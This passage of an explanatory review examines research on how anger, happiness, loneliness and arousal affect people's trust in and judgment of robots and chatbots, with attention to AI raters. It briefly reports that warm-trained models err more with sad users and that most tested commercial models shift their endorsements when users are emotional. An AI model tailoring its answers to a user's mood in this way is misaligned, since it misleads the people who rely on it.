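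A *p*-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the emotion had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when *p* is below 0.05, so about one test in 20 will be significant even when nothing is going on. The chance of at least one such false alarm in *m* independent tests is:

1 − 0.95^*m*

If there are no real effects, 20 independent tests at the 5% significance threshold have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. In their standard versions, the three trust scales have 23 questions in total. Zieger and colleagues could test each question for an overall difference between the emotion groups and for whether that difference depended on the robot's reliability, which makes 46 tests. About 2.3 of these should be significant by chance, and they found two.

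The results for whole scales are similar. The paper reports 24 of them, such as the robot's likeability and the driver's workload, which gives 48 tests involving emotion. Chance alone would produce about 2.4 significant results, and again there were two. Happy students found the driving more physically demanding, and ratings of the robot's warmth depended on a combination of emotion and reliability. Answers to related questions tend to be correlated, so the formula above is only approximate here, but the expected number of false positives stays the same.

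A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. Zieger and colleagues used it to check whether the writing exercise had changed students' feelings, but they report no such correction for the trust questions. With 46 tests the threshold would be about 0.001, and neither question's p-value is close to that. The two effects could still be real, but finding out would require a new experiment designed to test only those two questions.

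The lack of an effect on the main trust scale isn't strong evidence that mood doesn't matter, either. Students' trust averaged 4.89 for the reliable robot and 4.66 for the unreliable one, which got a third of the details wrong. That difference wasn't significant, although students did rate the reliable robot as more intelligent. If that many errors hardly changed the trust scores, a passing mood might not change them visibly even if it mattered. With only 16 people in each group, the difference between angry and happy students has a margin of error of roughly three-quarters of a point. An effect as large as the one Dunn and Schweitzer found at the train station, where happy and angry people differed by 1.7 points, is therefore very unlikely for these robots, but a drop of a few tenths of a point remains possible.

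The emotions were also weak and short-lived. Average anger in the angry group rose from 1.06 to 3.13 on a seven-point scale after the writing exercise, but fell to 1.44 by the end of the experiment. Much of the anger may have faded before the students answered the trust questions. If a rater's irritation fades as quickly, an argument at home would affect her first few labels of the day more than the rest.

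The simulator study also measured how well students understood what was happening on the road, which is closer to the work of checking AI. The researchers paused each drive twice and asked the students what they could see, what it meant and what would happen next. The happy group scored 52%, significantly lower than the neutral group (71%) and the angry group (72%) (*p* < 0.01 for each comparison). This fits Forgas's view that cheerful people pay less attention to detail. However, the writing exercise had not made the happy group significantly happier. Their average rose only from 3.93 to 4.40, so the 16 students in that group may have been less observant to begin with.

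### Feelings before the task and feelings during it

The feelings people bring to a task may affect their trust in a machine less than the feelings the machine causes. *Affective Process in Multi-User Interaction and Trust in Shared Technology* (Xu, 2016), a dissertation at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, examined both. Participants looked at pleasant, neutral or unpleasant images and then worked in pairs on several computer tasks at once, with one person operating the technology and the other using it passively. Xu varied the reliability of the technology and the difficulty of the tasks. Software estimated participants' emotions from videos of their faces as they worked, and participants completed a survey about trust afterward.

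The images had no significant overall effect on trust. In Xu's analysis, though, the images were linked to the feelings people showed during the task, and those feelings were linked to how much people trusted the technology. The feelings statistically accounted for indirect effects of both the images and the working conditions on trust.

The images had an indirect effect but no overall effect, which can happen when the images also influence trust in some other way that cancels the indirect effect, or when the overall effect is too small for the experiment to detect. The indirect effect could also be misleading, because Xu controlled which images people saw but not how they felt during the task. People who were doing well may have smiled more and also trusted the technology more, without the smiling affecting their trust.

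If Xu is right, an argument before work would affect a rater's labels mainly by changing how she reacts to the answers. For example, she might find a patronizing answer more annoying than usual and rate it lower as a result. Her annoyance would then be partly integral and partly incidental. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) likewise concerns emotions caused by an automated car's performance, so it cannot show what happens when someone gets into the car already upset.

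Stanford News' *Stanford researchers study trust in autonomous products* describes two identical experiments by Ting Liao and Erin MacDonald on trust in a smart speaker. The 63 participants looked at images meant to put them in a good mood, a bad mood or neither, and then asked the speaker ten set questions. The speaker was switched off, and the answers were recordings played from underneath it, some more accurate or helpful than others. After each answer, participants rated their satisfaction and said whether it had met their expectations. At the end, they described how much they trusted the speaker.

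Trust depended most on how well people thought the speaker had performed. Liao and MacDonald had expected sad people to be more suspicious and happy people more trusting, but mood made no difference among people who found the speaker's answers unsatisfactory. Among people who thought it had met their expectations, both the good-mood and bad-mood groups trusted it more than the neutral group did. The researchers did not investigate why, but they suggested that people may be more tolerant of a product when they are emotional.

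The effect appeared only among the satisfied participants in a small sample. If the 63 participants were divided evenly among the three moods, each group had 21 people, and fewer once the dissatisfied ones are excluded. Selecting people by satisfaction can also bias the comparison, because mood may affect satisfaction. If a bad mood makes people harder to please, those who are satisfied anyway will tend to be unusually trusting, so they will report more trust even if the mood did nothing to increase it. This could explain the result for the bad-mood group, but not for the good-mood group.

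Of these experiments, this one is the most like rating chatbot answers, because participants judged ten answers of differing quality. It could have tested whether mood affects how well people tell good answers from bad ones, by comparing the gap between their ratings of the two in each mood. The reported mood effect is on overall trust in the speaker, which doesn't show whether that gap changed.

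### Anger at humanlike chatbots

The most extensive work on anger is about customer service. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) began with 461,689 conversations between customers and a telecommunications company's chatbot in one European country, from September 2016 to August 2017. Customers rated 34,639 of the conversations, about 7.5%, and gave an average of 2.16 stars out of five.

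The chatbot had a name, a cartoon picture of a young woman, and a profile page with her likes and dislikes. Every customer saw the same character, so the researchers counted how often each customer typed its name as a sign of how much that customer treated it like a person. They measured anger by the share of angry words in the customer's messages. They also adjusted for how well the software had recognized those messages and for how few customers leave ratings.

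Customers who used the name gave lower ratings when they were angry, but not when they used no angry words. The combined effect of anger and name use was only just significant (*p* = 0.05). Customers used the name about three times in every 100 conversations, and angry words were also rare, so few conversations can have contained both. Some customers probably became angry because the chatbot had failed them, which would be a good reason to give it a low rating. The researchers' checks confirmed that anger arose partly during the conversation.

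They followed this with four experiments on people recruited online. Participants read a story about buying a camera before a trip and imagined themselves in it. In the version of the first story meant to make them angry, the camera arrived late and broken, and customer service had put them on hold and passed them from one person to another. Participants then contacted either the "Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie", which had a face and wrote in the first person. Otherwise, the two systems followed the same script, much of it drop-down menus.

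In the first experiment, with 197 people in the analysis, angry participants gave the plain system 2.58 stars and Jamie 2.09. Participants who had read a calmer version of the story gave them 3.16 and 3.44, which was not a significant difference. Anger therefore lowered the ratings of both systems, and lowered Jamie's more. In another version with a sad story, sad participants gave the plain system 1.90 stars and Jamie 2.53. As in Dunn and Schweitzer's work on trust, anger and sadness had different effects.

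The table gives the average ratings by angry participants in all four experiments. They rated satisfaction from 1 to 5 and everything else from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | What angry participants rated | Plain system | Humanlike system |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Satisfaction with the chatbot | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Second, problem left open | The company | 5.06 | 4.28 |
| Third | Their intention to buy | 3.57 | 2.73 |
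| Fourth, no warning | The company | 4.63 | 3.90 |
| Fourth, with a warning | The company | 4.25 | 4.32 |

In the second experiment, with 365 people, participants who got a clear solution to their problem were also angry, but they rated the company about equally with either system. Among those whose problem remained open, a version of Jamie without a face scored 4.69, between the other two.

Crolic and colleagues think that a humanlike chatbot raises people's expectations, and that angry people punish it when it falls short. In their third experiment, 171 people rated their expectations before the chat, which averaged 5.50 for Jamie, the humanlike chatbot, and 4.94 for the plain system. Afterward, participants rated the two about equally on performance, at 3.88 and 4.09. Calm participants were also disappointed, but their intention to buy did not depend on which system they had used. The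 evidence that disappointment affected angry people more than calm people was weak, because the direct test of that difference was not significant.

The fourth experiment tested the explanation by lowering expectations. All 302 participants read the angry story. Before using the system, half of them saw a message telling them not to get their hopes too high because it was just a bot. The penalty for being humanlike disappeared among those who saw the message. But the message did not improve ratings overall, because it raised the company's rating by 0.42 points when people used Jamie and lowered it by 0.38 points when they used the plain system.

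Anger in these experiments was not entirely incidental, because participants were angry at the company. It is reasonable to think less of a company that keeps customers on hold, but harder to justify rating the same service lower because it came with a name and a face. The evidence for this penalty is consistent but not overwhelming. The main tests of whether it depended on anger, on the outcome or on the warning gave *p*-values of 0.05, 0.02, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.04 across the five studies. Large studies of a solid effect would usually produce some much smaller values. Participants also only imagined being angry. Even the calm version of the first story scored 5.46 out of 7 for how angry and frustrated it would make people, compared with 6.06 for the angry version.

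If the effect is real, it could change preference labels. General harshness cancels out when a rater compares two answers, but harshness directed mainly at chatty, humanlike answers would not. A rater might prefer a chatty answer on a calm day and a plain one on an angry day, even though neither answer's accuracy has changed. It is uncertain whether this happens with current chatbots, because Crolic and colleagues found no penalty when the chatbot solved the problem, and current chatbots can solve many problems that a menu-driven system from 2022 could not.

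### Newer experiments with AI advice

Olesja Lammert at Paderborn University in Germany has studied how emotional people respond to computer advice that comes with an explanation. Her dissertation, *Human Factors in XAI* (Lammert, 2025), includes several experiments in which people chose between gambles, received a recommendation and could then change their choice. In an early experiment, participants spent five minutes recalling something that had made them happy or anxious. The researchers simulated the advice system by hand, and only six participants changed their decision after its explanation.

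In her last experiment, published separately as *Can AI Regulate Your Emotions?*, Lammert made every participant angry. Some had first read an instruction to stay neutral and approach the task analytically. The system then gave a recommendation alone, with the main reasons for it, or with a reminder that emotions might be influencing the decision. Participants relied on the advice more when it came with the reasons or the reminder. They also relied on it more if they had read the instruction.

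There was no calm group, so these results show what changes reliance among people who are already angry, but not how anger itself affects reliance. It is also unclear whether relying more on the advice led to better choices, because the best choice between a safe gamble and a risky one depends partly on how much risk a person likes. In another of Lammert's experiments, people who followed the advice reported more trust when the system gave no explanation than when it gave most kinds of explanation, yet people were more likely to follow the advice when the system explained the main reasons for it. A rise in trust therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people will rely on a system more.

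Other researchers at Paderborn University have studied how critically people examine advice, which is closer to discernment. According to *Between excitement and composure*, 73 people imagined emotional situations and then worked on a task that was either solvable or impossible, while the researchers measured their heart rates. The results suggested that people who were moderately aroused (neither very calm nor very worked up) examined AI recommendations more critically. They may only have been harsher, so researchers would have to measure their accuracy separately.

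*Influence of prior and task generated emotions on XAI explanation retention* (2025) describes an experiment that induced happiness or fear in people before they used a decision aid, then measured how well they remembered and understood its explanations. A supervisor who forgets why an agent wants to delete a folder will find it harder to notice a bad reason, but understanding an explanation is only part of judging whether the advice is right. Other experiments measure how the machine affects people's emotions. UCLA Anderson Review reports that in one experiment with more than 1,200 people, those who used an empathetic chatbot were less angry than those who used one that did not acknowledge their feelings.

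As of December 2026, researchers do not appear to have published an experiment that induces an emotion and then has people check a current language model's answers for errors. They could run one without much difficulty by putting people in different moods and giving them all the same saved answers, half of them flawed. Live conversations would be less suitable because the model might respond differently to an upset user, as five of six commercial models did in tests reported in *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2026).

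Such an experiment would not need to be very large. Suppose each person judges 50 flawed and 50 sound answers, and true sensitivity, d′, varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.5. About 60 people in each mood would then give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in d′ of 0.3. With a fall of that size, a rater who normally makes 20 errors in 100 answers would make about four or five more.

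## Surveys and trials on loneliness and companion chatbots

Psychologists define loneliness as a gap between the relationships people have and the ones they want, so people can feel lonely even around others. It can last for months or years, unlike the moods that researchers produce with film clips. Some people talk to chatbots to relieve it. A lonely rater might prefer a friendly answer because she enjoys the company, or hesitate to criticize a chatbot she sees as having feelings. Most of the research consists of surveys and of trials in which people use a chatbot for several weeks. These studies measure how people feel about a chatbot much more often than how well they judge it.

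### Seeing a mind in a machine

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as intentions or feelings, to something that isn't human. Nicholas Epley and colleagues proposed that people partly make up for a lack of company this way. *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (2008) reports three studies testing the idea. In one, chronically lonely people anthropomorphized technological gadgets more than others did. In the other two, the researchers made participants feel lonely and found similar effects on belief in supernatural beings and on how people saw pets. Feeling bad in general did not seem to explain the results.

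Only the gadget study was about machines. It compared people who already differed in loneliness, so it cannot show that feeling lonely temporarily changes how someone sees a machine.

An experiment that Jennifer Bartz and two colleagues at McGill University published in 2016 comes closer. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to “Reconnect” Through Anthropomorphism*, 178 people took part online. Some thought and wrote about someone they were close to and trusted, and the rest about an acquaintance. All then rated four gadgets, including an alarm clock that rolls off the nightstand when it rings. Those who had thought about someone close saw the gadgets as less human. Lonelier participants saw them as more human, but loneliness was a weaker predictor than attachment anxiety, which is a preoccupation with closeness and a sensitivity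 to rejection.

If a few minutes of writing can change how human an alarm clock seems, a rater's view of a chatbot might also change from day to day, perhaps depending on whether she has just spoken to a friend.

Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) found little or no support for a link between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism when they repeated the comparison with 885 people in the United States (*Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*). Reviewers had approved the plan before any data were collected, so the researchers could not choose an analysis based on its results. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.09, while a study of 178 people has the same chance only if the correlation is at least about 0.21. At 0.09, loneliness would account for less than 1% of the differences between people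 in how much they anthropomorphize.

A floor effect in the measure of anthropomorphism may have hidden a link with loneliness. If nearly everyone says that an alarm clock has no intentions, lonely people have little room to differ from anyone else. John Protzko's biggest concern in his review, published in the editorial record *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism* (Chambers, 2024), was how low the anthropomorphism scores were.

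Questions that correlate weakly with one another would also make a link harder to see, because their total is a noisy measure. The usual formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). Suppose the true correlation is 0.20, the loneliness questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9 and the gadget questions have a reliability of only 0.5. The observed correlation would be about 0.13, which a study of 885 people would still detect about 98% of the time. Noise alone is therefore unlikely to have hidden a link of that size, and the floor effect is the more serious problem. The floor effect might be less of a problem with chatbots, since people probably find it easier to imagine a mind behind fluent conversation than inside an alarm clock.

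Xiao and colleagues also found that people anthropomorphized gadgets more when they thought they had less control over them. Language models are harder to predict than most gadgets, so people may anthropomorphize them for reasons unrelated to loneliness.

The replication did not include the experiments that made people feel lonely. Chambers notes that later studies have had mixed results, particularly when researchers tried to change how connected people felt. It is therefore still uncertain whether temporary loneliness makes a machine seem more human. For understanding how raters' emotional states affect their judgments, this matters more than the average difference between lonely and sociable people.

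### Humanlike assistants and virtual people

Newer studies use software designed to seem human. In *Positive emotional responses to anthropomorphic virtual learning assistants among university students*, Tian and Qiu (2026) showed Chinese students different versions of an on-screen learning assistant. In two of their four experiments, students first answered three questions about loneliness and then saw either a plain or a humanlike version, chosen at random. In one, with 270 students, the humanlike version was a crown-shaped character with a cheerful face and moving limbs. In the other, with 224 students, the humanlike version called itself "I" and encouraged students warmly.

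The humanlike versions had a larger effect on lonelier students. The table gives the increase in positive feelings for students one standard deviation below and above average loneliness. The students rated their feelings from 1 to 5.

| Humanlike feature | Less lonely students | Lonelier students |
|---|---|---|
| Face and movement | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| Warm, first-person language | 0.50 | 1.76 |

Each student saw a randomly assigned version, so the design is the likely cause of the overall increase. But loneliness itself may not explain why lonelier students responded more strongly, because they may also have been shyer or more anxious about rejection.

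Some of the figures are hard to believe. In an earlier experiment in the series, adding a smiling face, a thumbs-up and a headset to an app icon raised positive feelings by almost two points, or about 2.6 standard deviations. That is larger than the difference in trust between happy and angry people in Dunn and Schweitzer's train station study. The results in the table also imply that loneliness scores had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points in one experiment and 0.7 in the other, although both used the same questions and recruited students in similar ways. Another team should repeat these experiments before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

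If the pattern is real, it could affect choices between two answers. A lonely rater would enjoy the chatty answer more than the plain one, so her preference wouldn't cancel out as general leniency does when it raises both ratings equally. In Crolic and colleagues' experiments, angry customers gave humanlike chatbots lower ratings, so loneliness and anger might shift the same comparison in opposite directions. But Tian and Qiu asked students how the assistant made them feel, not whether its answers were correct.

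Zou and Huang (2026), in *Older adults’ social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts*, studied willingness to buy, which is closer to acting on a machine's advice. They showed 372 Chinese adults aged 65 and over the same short videos of AI-generated characters. Such characters speak to viewers like family members and recommend products. Lonelier viewers felt more strongly that the characters were present and had more empathy for them. Viewers who felt more empathy were more willing to buy.

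Because everyone saw the same videos, the survey shows only that these responses are correlated. It also does not measure discernment, which would require comparing viewers' willingness to buy good products with their willingness to buy bad ones.

### Trials lasting several weeks

Companion chatbots are built for ongoing emotional conversation. Replika, for example, offers users a single artificial friend, while Character.AI lets them design characters and talk to those made by others. People also use general assistants such as ChatGPT for company.

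*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial, in which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, every day for four weeks. The researchers asked for at least five minutes a day, and participants averaged 5.3. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked).

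Every group in the trial used a chatbot, so it is better suited to comparing ways of using one than to testing whether chatbots reduce loneliness. Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could have caused the fall.

The table gives the main differences at the end of the trial, after adjusting for participants' initial scores and the time they spent chatting. Emotional dependence means feeling a need for the chatbot and distress without it. Problematic use means excessive or compulsive use that causes harm.

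| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Expressive voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |

All of these differences were statistically significant but small. Loneliness scores ran from 1 to 4 and had a standard deviation of 0.77 at the start, so the differences in loneliness were at most about a twentieth of a standard deviation. People with personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent, which doesn't fit the simple idea that intimate conversation makes people dependent.

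Adjusting for chatting time makes the comparison between voice and text harder to interpret. People with the expressive voice chatted for 6.2 minutes a day on average, and people with text for 4.4. Someone who chatted for six minutes a day was therefore typical of the expressive-voice group but unusually keen for the text group. If keen users tend to become more dependent, the adjustment will make text look worse than voice even if neither has any effect.

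Participants who chatted for longer each day were lonelier at the end, socialized less and were more dependent on the chatbot. But they chose how long to chat. A participant whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked to the chatbot more.

Fang and colleagues measured people's tendency to become attached to others at the start of the trial. People with a stronger tendency were lonelier four weeks later, after adjusting for their initial loneliness. The researchers measured trust in the chatbot only at the end. People who trusted it more were also more dependent on it and reported more problematic use. Trust could have led to dependence or the reverse, or enjoyable conversations could have produced both.

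One exploratory result is stronger evidence of a causal effect, because the researchers randomly assigned each voice user a male- or female-sounding voice. Pre-existing differences are therefore an unlikely explanation, though this was one of many comparisons and could be a false positive. People whose chatbot had a voice of the opposite gender to their own were lonelier and more dependent at the end, by 0.17 and 0.16 respectively. Both figures are larger than any in the table.

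The trial, with more than 300,000 messages, would have been a good opportunity to test discernment. Showing participants a few saved answers with known errors, at the start and again after four weeks, would have revealed whether dependent users missed more of the errors. The trust questionnaire cannot measure this.

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano ran a smaller trial that did have a comparison group without a chatbot. They randomly assigned 183 people to talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. Talking to the chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. If the two groups were about equal in size, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed effects as small as those Fang and colleagues report.

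Among the chatbot users, those who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human. Those who saw it as more human said that talking to it had affected their relationships with family and friends more. This fits Epley's account, in this case with a machine that people could talk to. However, the researchers did not control how much connection people wanted, and they measured people's social lives rather than how accurately they judged what the chatbot said.

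### What companion users report and what they write

People who choose a companion chatbot may differ from volunteers who use one because a researcher asks them to. Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and colleagues at Stanford University surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI for *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The users picked one main reason for talking to the chatbots, such as getting information, passing the time or having a personal relationship with them (companionship). People with fewer social contacts were more likely to choose companionship, and those who did reported lower well-being. The difference in well-being was greater among those who used the chatbots intensively and told them more about themselves.

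Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* quotes Diyi Yang, who leads the laboratory, as saying that many people feel lonelier when they engage with AI. The survey does not establish this, because unhappy people may turn to chatbots for company. The same pattern would then appear even if the chatbots made them feel slightly better. Zhang and colleagues collected real conversations from 244 of the users and used them to study well-being, but did not test whether lonely users believed more false statements.

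Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) took the closest look at trust in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, using a different set of donated conversations that adults had with Replika and Character.AI. They removed 41 that were only role-play, because users playing a character don't necessarily mean what they type, and kept 114 from 110 people. Three to five people coded each conversation for 14 signs of emotional reliance and, separately, for signs of harm connected with the chatbot.

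The researchers called one of the signs "parasocial trust". A parasocial relationship is one-sided, like a viewer's feeling of friendship with a television presenter. The coders used this label when a user treated the chatbot's personal advice as credible, and they found it in 201 messages across 22 of the 114 conversations. In 13 conversations, users showed what the researchers called deference by letting the chatbot settle an emotional question, such as whether they were overthinking a relationship problem.

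Neither code records whether the trust was misplaced. For example, one companion encouraged a user to see a doctor if her health got worse, and trusting that advice would have been sensible. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that over-reliance is harder to define for emotional support than for advice that is either right or wrong. They therefore looked for reliance that was compulsive, excluded other people or reduced the user's independence.

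Some users in the conversations were also critical while upset. One man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and when it then asked for his name, he complained that it wasn't listening. He was also dissatisfied with its sentimental replies and pressed for practical advice until he got some.

The coders found harm in only 12 conversations. It often appeared alongside parasocial trust, most often as dependency. The definitions partly explain this, because the researchers counted dependency as a harm and emotional dependence as a sign of reliance, and the two overlap. They did not compare lonelier users with less lonely ones, so the conversations cannot show whether loneliness makes this kind of trust more common.

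### Whether these bonds are attachment or addiction

Researchers disagree about what to call the bonds that people form with chatbots. Attachment theory began as an account of infants and their caregivers. In this theory, a person who is attached to someone, and not just fond of them, wants to be near them, turns to them when distressed, explores the world more confidently because of them, and suffers when separated from them.

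*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. The studies showed that people can form meaningful connections with these machines, but provided too little evidence that the connections amounted to attachment or to a distinct behavioral addiction. The reviewers argue that researchers often use "attachment", "dependence" and "addiction" for quite different experiences, and group together technologies as different as care robots and language models.

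The records of their original search had not survived, so they reconstructed the set of studies and do not claim that it is complete. A dozen studies can show that a case is unproven, but they can't show that attachment to chatbots is rare or impossible.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that all four signs of attachment appear in the use of AI companions, and that companions bring them out especially strongly. It also argues that companions lead people to feel they must look after the software. For example, one user in the conversations that Nguyen and colleagues read felt guilty about not making enough time for her chatbot.

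The two sides are partly answering different questions. To argue that attachment theory is relevant, one side only needs to find each sign in some users, while the reviewers want studies showing that the bonds meet the full definition. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes striking evidence of distress at separation from Jaime Banks's research on users of a companion called Soulmate. Most of them described its shutdown as a death, and some tried to recreate their companions on other services. Such widespread grief seems to go beyond ordinary disappointment with a product, although the users most willing to talk to a researcher may be those the shutdown hurt most.

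Most people in the larger studies seem much less involved. After a week of use, participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues averaged 1.45 for emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5, though most had never used a companion app before. Nguyen and colleagues found distress about attachment in only two of their 114 conversations, and signs of compulsive return in one. But transcripts are a poor way to detect compulsive use, because someone who cannot stop opening an app may never mention it.

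Addiction is different from attachment. Dolan explains that addiction requires people to lose control of a habit, let it crowd out the rest of their lives, or keep going despite serious harm. Turning to a chatbot for reassurance every night does not meet that standard by itself. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, notes that no official diagnosis exists for addiction to social chatbots. Surveys do find warning signs in some groups. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who thought more highly of the relationship reported more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. The researchers recruited participants from social media groups about companion chatbots, where enthusiastic users are likely to be overrepresented.

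Attachment anxiety, which includes worry about rejection, may be a better warning sign of problematic chatbot use than loneliness is. Dolan describes a survey in which people with more attachment anxiety reported more problematic use, particularly if they tended to see the AI as humanlike. Bartz found that attachment anxiety predicted seeing gadgets as human better than loneliness did. The trait is fairly stable, so it would make some evaluators consistently different from others but wouldn't explain why one person's judgments change from day to day.

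Trusting a chatbot could be enough to stop an evaluator from checking it, even if she is not attached or addicted to it. The dispute over attachment and addiction matters more for predicting when she would turn to it. If a chatbot serves as a refuge in distress, people will consult it most when they are upset, and models trained to sound warm make more mistakes with sad users.

### A possible loop from loneliness to less checking

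These findings suggest how loneliness could gradually weaken judgment. A lonely person talks to a chatbot more, comes to trust it and checks its answers less. If the conversations also take time away from friends, she becomes lonelier and talks to it even more. The evidence for this loop is uneven.

Loneliness probably leads some people to chatbots. Zhang and colleagues found that people with fewer social contacts were more likely to use chatbots for companionship. In a study that followed people over time, researchers concluded that loneliness may lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, and that this may make them lonelier, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. But greater chatbot use did not lead to a further decline in feelings of social connection. The researchers described their analyses as exploratory and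 urged caution.

Other research finds that companion chatbots relieve loneliness, at least temporarily. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* cites experiments by De Freitas and colleagues in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, mainly because people felt heard. Both results could be true, since pleasant conversations with a chatbot can improve someone's evening and still leave them with fewer friends a year later. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes research that reached a similar conclusion, but stresses that the effects depend heavily on the circumstances.

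There is much less evidence that companionship increases trust in what a chatbot says. Fang and colleagues did not measure trust at the start, so they could not tell whether it rose. People may also keep their affection for a chatbot separate from their trust in what it says. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* describes the idea of dual consciousness, in which users know that a chatbot cannot truly care about them but feel connected to it anyway. Such users might also enjoy a chatbot's company while doubting its factual claims.

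Trust can lead people to rely on a machine more, as Merritt found in the later part of her X-ray task. Researchers have not yet shown that trust has this effect on lonely people using current chatbots, or that relying on the chatbots more leads them to catch fewer errors.

If every part of the loop were real, users would accept more wrong answers as their trust grew. Suppose a chatbot gives a user 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and she accepts any answer she doesn't check. If she checks 40 at random and recognizes every mistake among them, she will accept six wrong answers on average. If trust leads her to check only 20, she will accept eight on average. This is a loss of discernment, because she accepts unchecked answers whether they are right or wrong. If she still checked 40 but excused the mistakes she found because she was fond of the chatbot, that would be leniency.

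The loop applies more directly to companion users than to paid raters. A user who clicks thumbs-up is judging the chatbot she trusts, whereas a rater usually compares answers from models she has no relationship with. A rater's feelings about her own companion chatbot would affect her labels only if they carried over to other chatbots, and researchers have not yet tested whether they do.

Users' clicks could also overrepresent the most involved users. Five of the 114 conversations that Nguyen and colleagues studied contained 61% of the messages with signs of emotional reliance. If the users in such conversations also click more often, a company that counted every click equally would give their judgments far more weight than their share of users justifies.

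## Attraction and romantic attachment: experiments and first-person accounts

Some people fall in love with chatbots. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) cites studies suggesting that users of romantic chatbots feel passion, intimacy and commitment, the three parts of love in a well-known psychological theory. Researchers are still working out how to measure these feelings. *Measuring Love Toward AI* (2026) introduces a questionnaire and explains that earlier studies often borrowed questions about human partners or favorite brands. Most experiments on how attraction affects judgment come from outside AI research and deal with sexual arousal, which is easier to induce than love.

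### Sexual arousal and judgment

*The Heat of the Moment* (Ariely and Loewenstein, 2006) reports the best-known experiment, in which 35 male students at the University of California, Berkeley, were each given a laptop to answer questions about sex in private, on a scale from 0 (no) to 100 (yes). The main comparison covers 24 of them, who answered the same questions both calm and aroused, at least a day apart. In the aroused session, the men looked at erotic photographs and masturbated, and the program accepted answers only while they rated their arousal at 75 or more out of 100.

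| Question (shortened) | Calm | Aroused |
|---|---|---|
| Would you tell a woman you loved her to improve your chance of sex? | 30 | 51 |
| Would you keep trying to have sex after your date says no? | 20 | 45 |
| Would you always use a condom with a new partner whose history you didn't know? | 88 | 69 |
| Can a woman get pregnant even if the man withdraws? | 92 | 92 |
| Would you believe a new acquaintance who told you she was on birth control? | 29 | 25 |

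The first three differences were statistically significant and the last two were not. The aroused men knew the risks as well as before but were less willing to act on that knowledge. Ariely and Loewenstein think that arousal makes other goals, such as safety or treating a partner decently, matter less. If attraction to a chatbot works the same way, a user might still recognize a doubtful answer but accept it because continuing the conversation matters more to her. The men also became no more trusting of a stranger's word, although only one question tested this.

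The experiment is also evidence that calm people mispredict what they will do when aroused. Many of the questions were about what the men would do in a sexual situation. A calm man who understood the effect of arousal could have allowed for it, and his two sets of answers would have matched. Psychologists call this kind of misprediction a hot-cold empathy gap and have found it for other states. For example, people who have just eaten are less likely than hungry people to choose a high-calorie snack for a later date.

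Experiencing arousal did not seem to help the men predict its effects. Twelve of them answered the questions while calm, then aroused, then calm again, and their two sets of calm answers did not differ significantly. The sample is small, but the result is a reason to doubt an evaluator who says she would notice if she were becoming attached.

Ariely and Loewenstein did not observe anyone's behavior, so they could not tell whether the calm or the aroused predictions were more accurate, though they suspect the aroused ones were. Arousal might have made the men answer more honestly without changing what they would do, but the researchers doubt this because embarrassing questions did not produce clearly larger differences than harmless ones. They also relied on the men's own ratings of their arousal, had no control over what happened in the men's homes, and studied no women.

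Imhoff and Schmidt, in *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal*, also object that the aroused men had to switch between photographs, an arousal meter and the questions, which was much harder than just answering. If some of them clicked carelessly, their answers would have moved toward the middle of the scale. On the questions where arousal was expected to raise the answers, the average did rise from 36 to 53. But careless clicking would also have pulled the answer about pregnancy down from 92 toward 50, and that answer did not change.

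Imhoff and Schmidt then ran two laboratory experiments, with 84 and 86 participants, in which men and women listened to recordings of erotic or neutral stories. Arousal again raised people's estimates of how likely they were to do uninhibited sexual things, in women as well as men. It did not affect their estimates for uninhibited nonsexual behavior. *Love on the Brain*, a thesis that also compared arousal with anger and amusement, found a smaller effect on sexual decisions than in 2006. The basic result therefore seems real, though probably weaker than it first looked.

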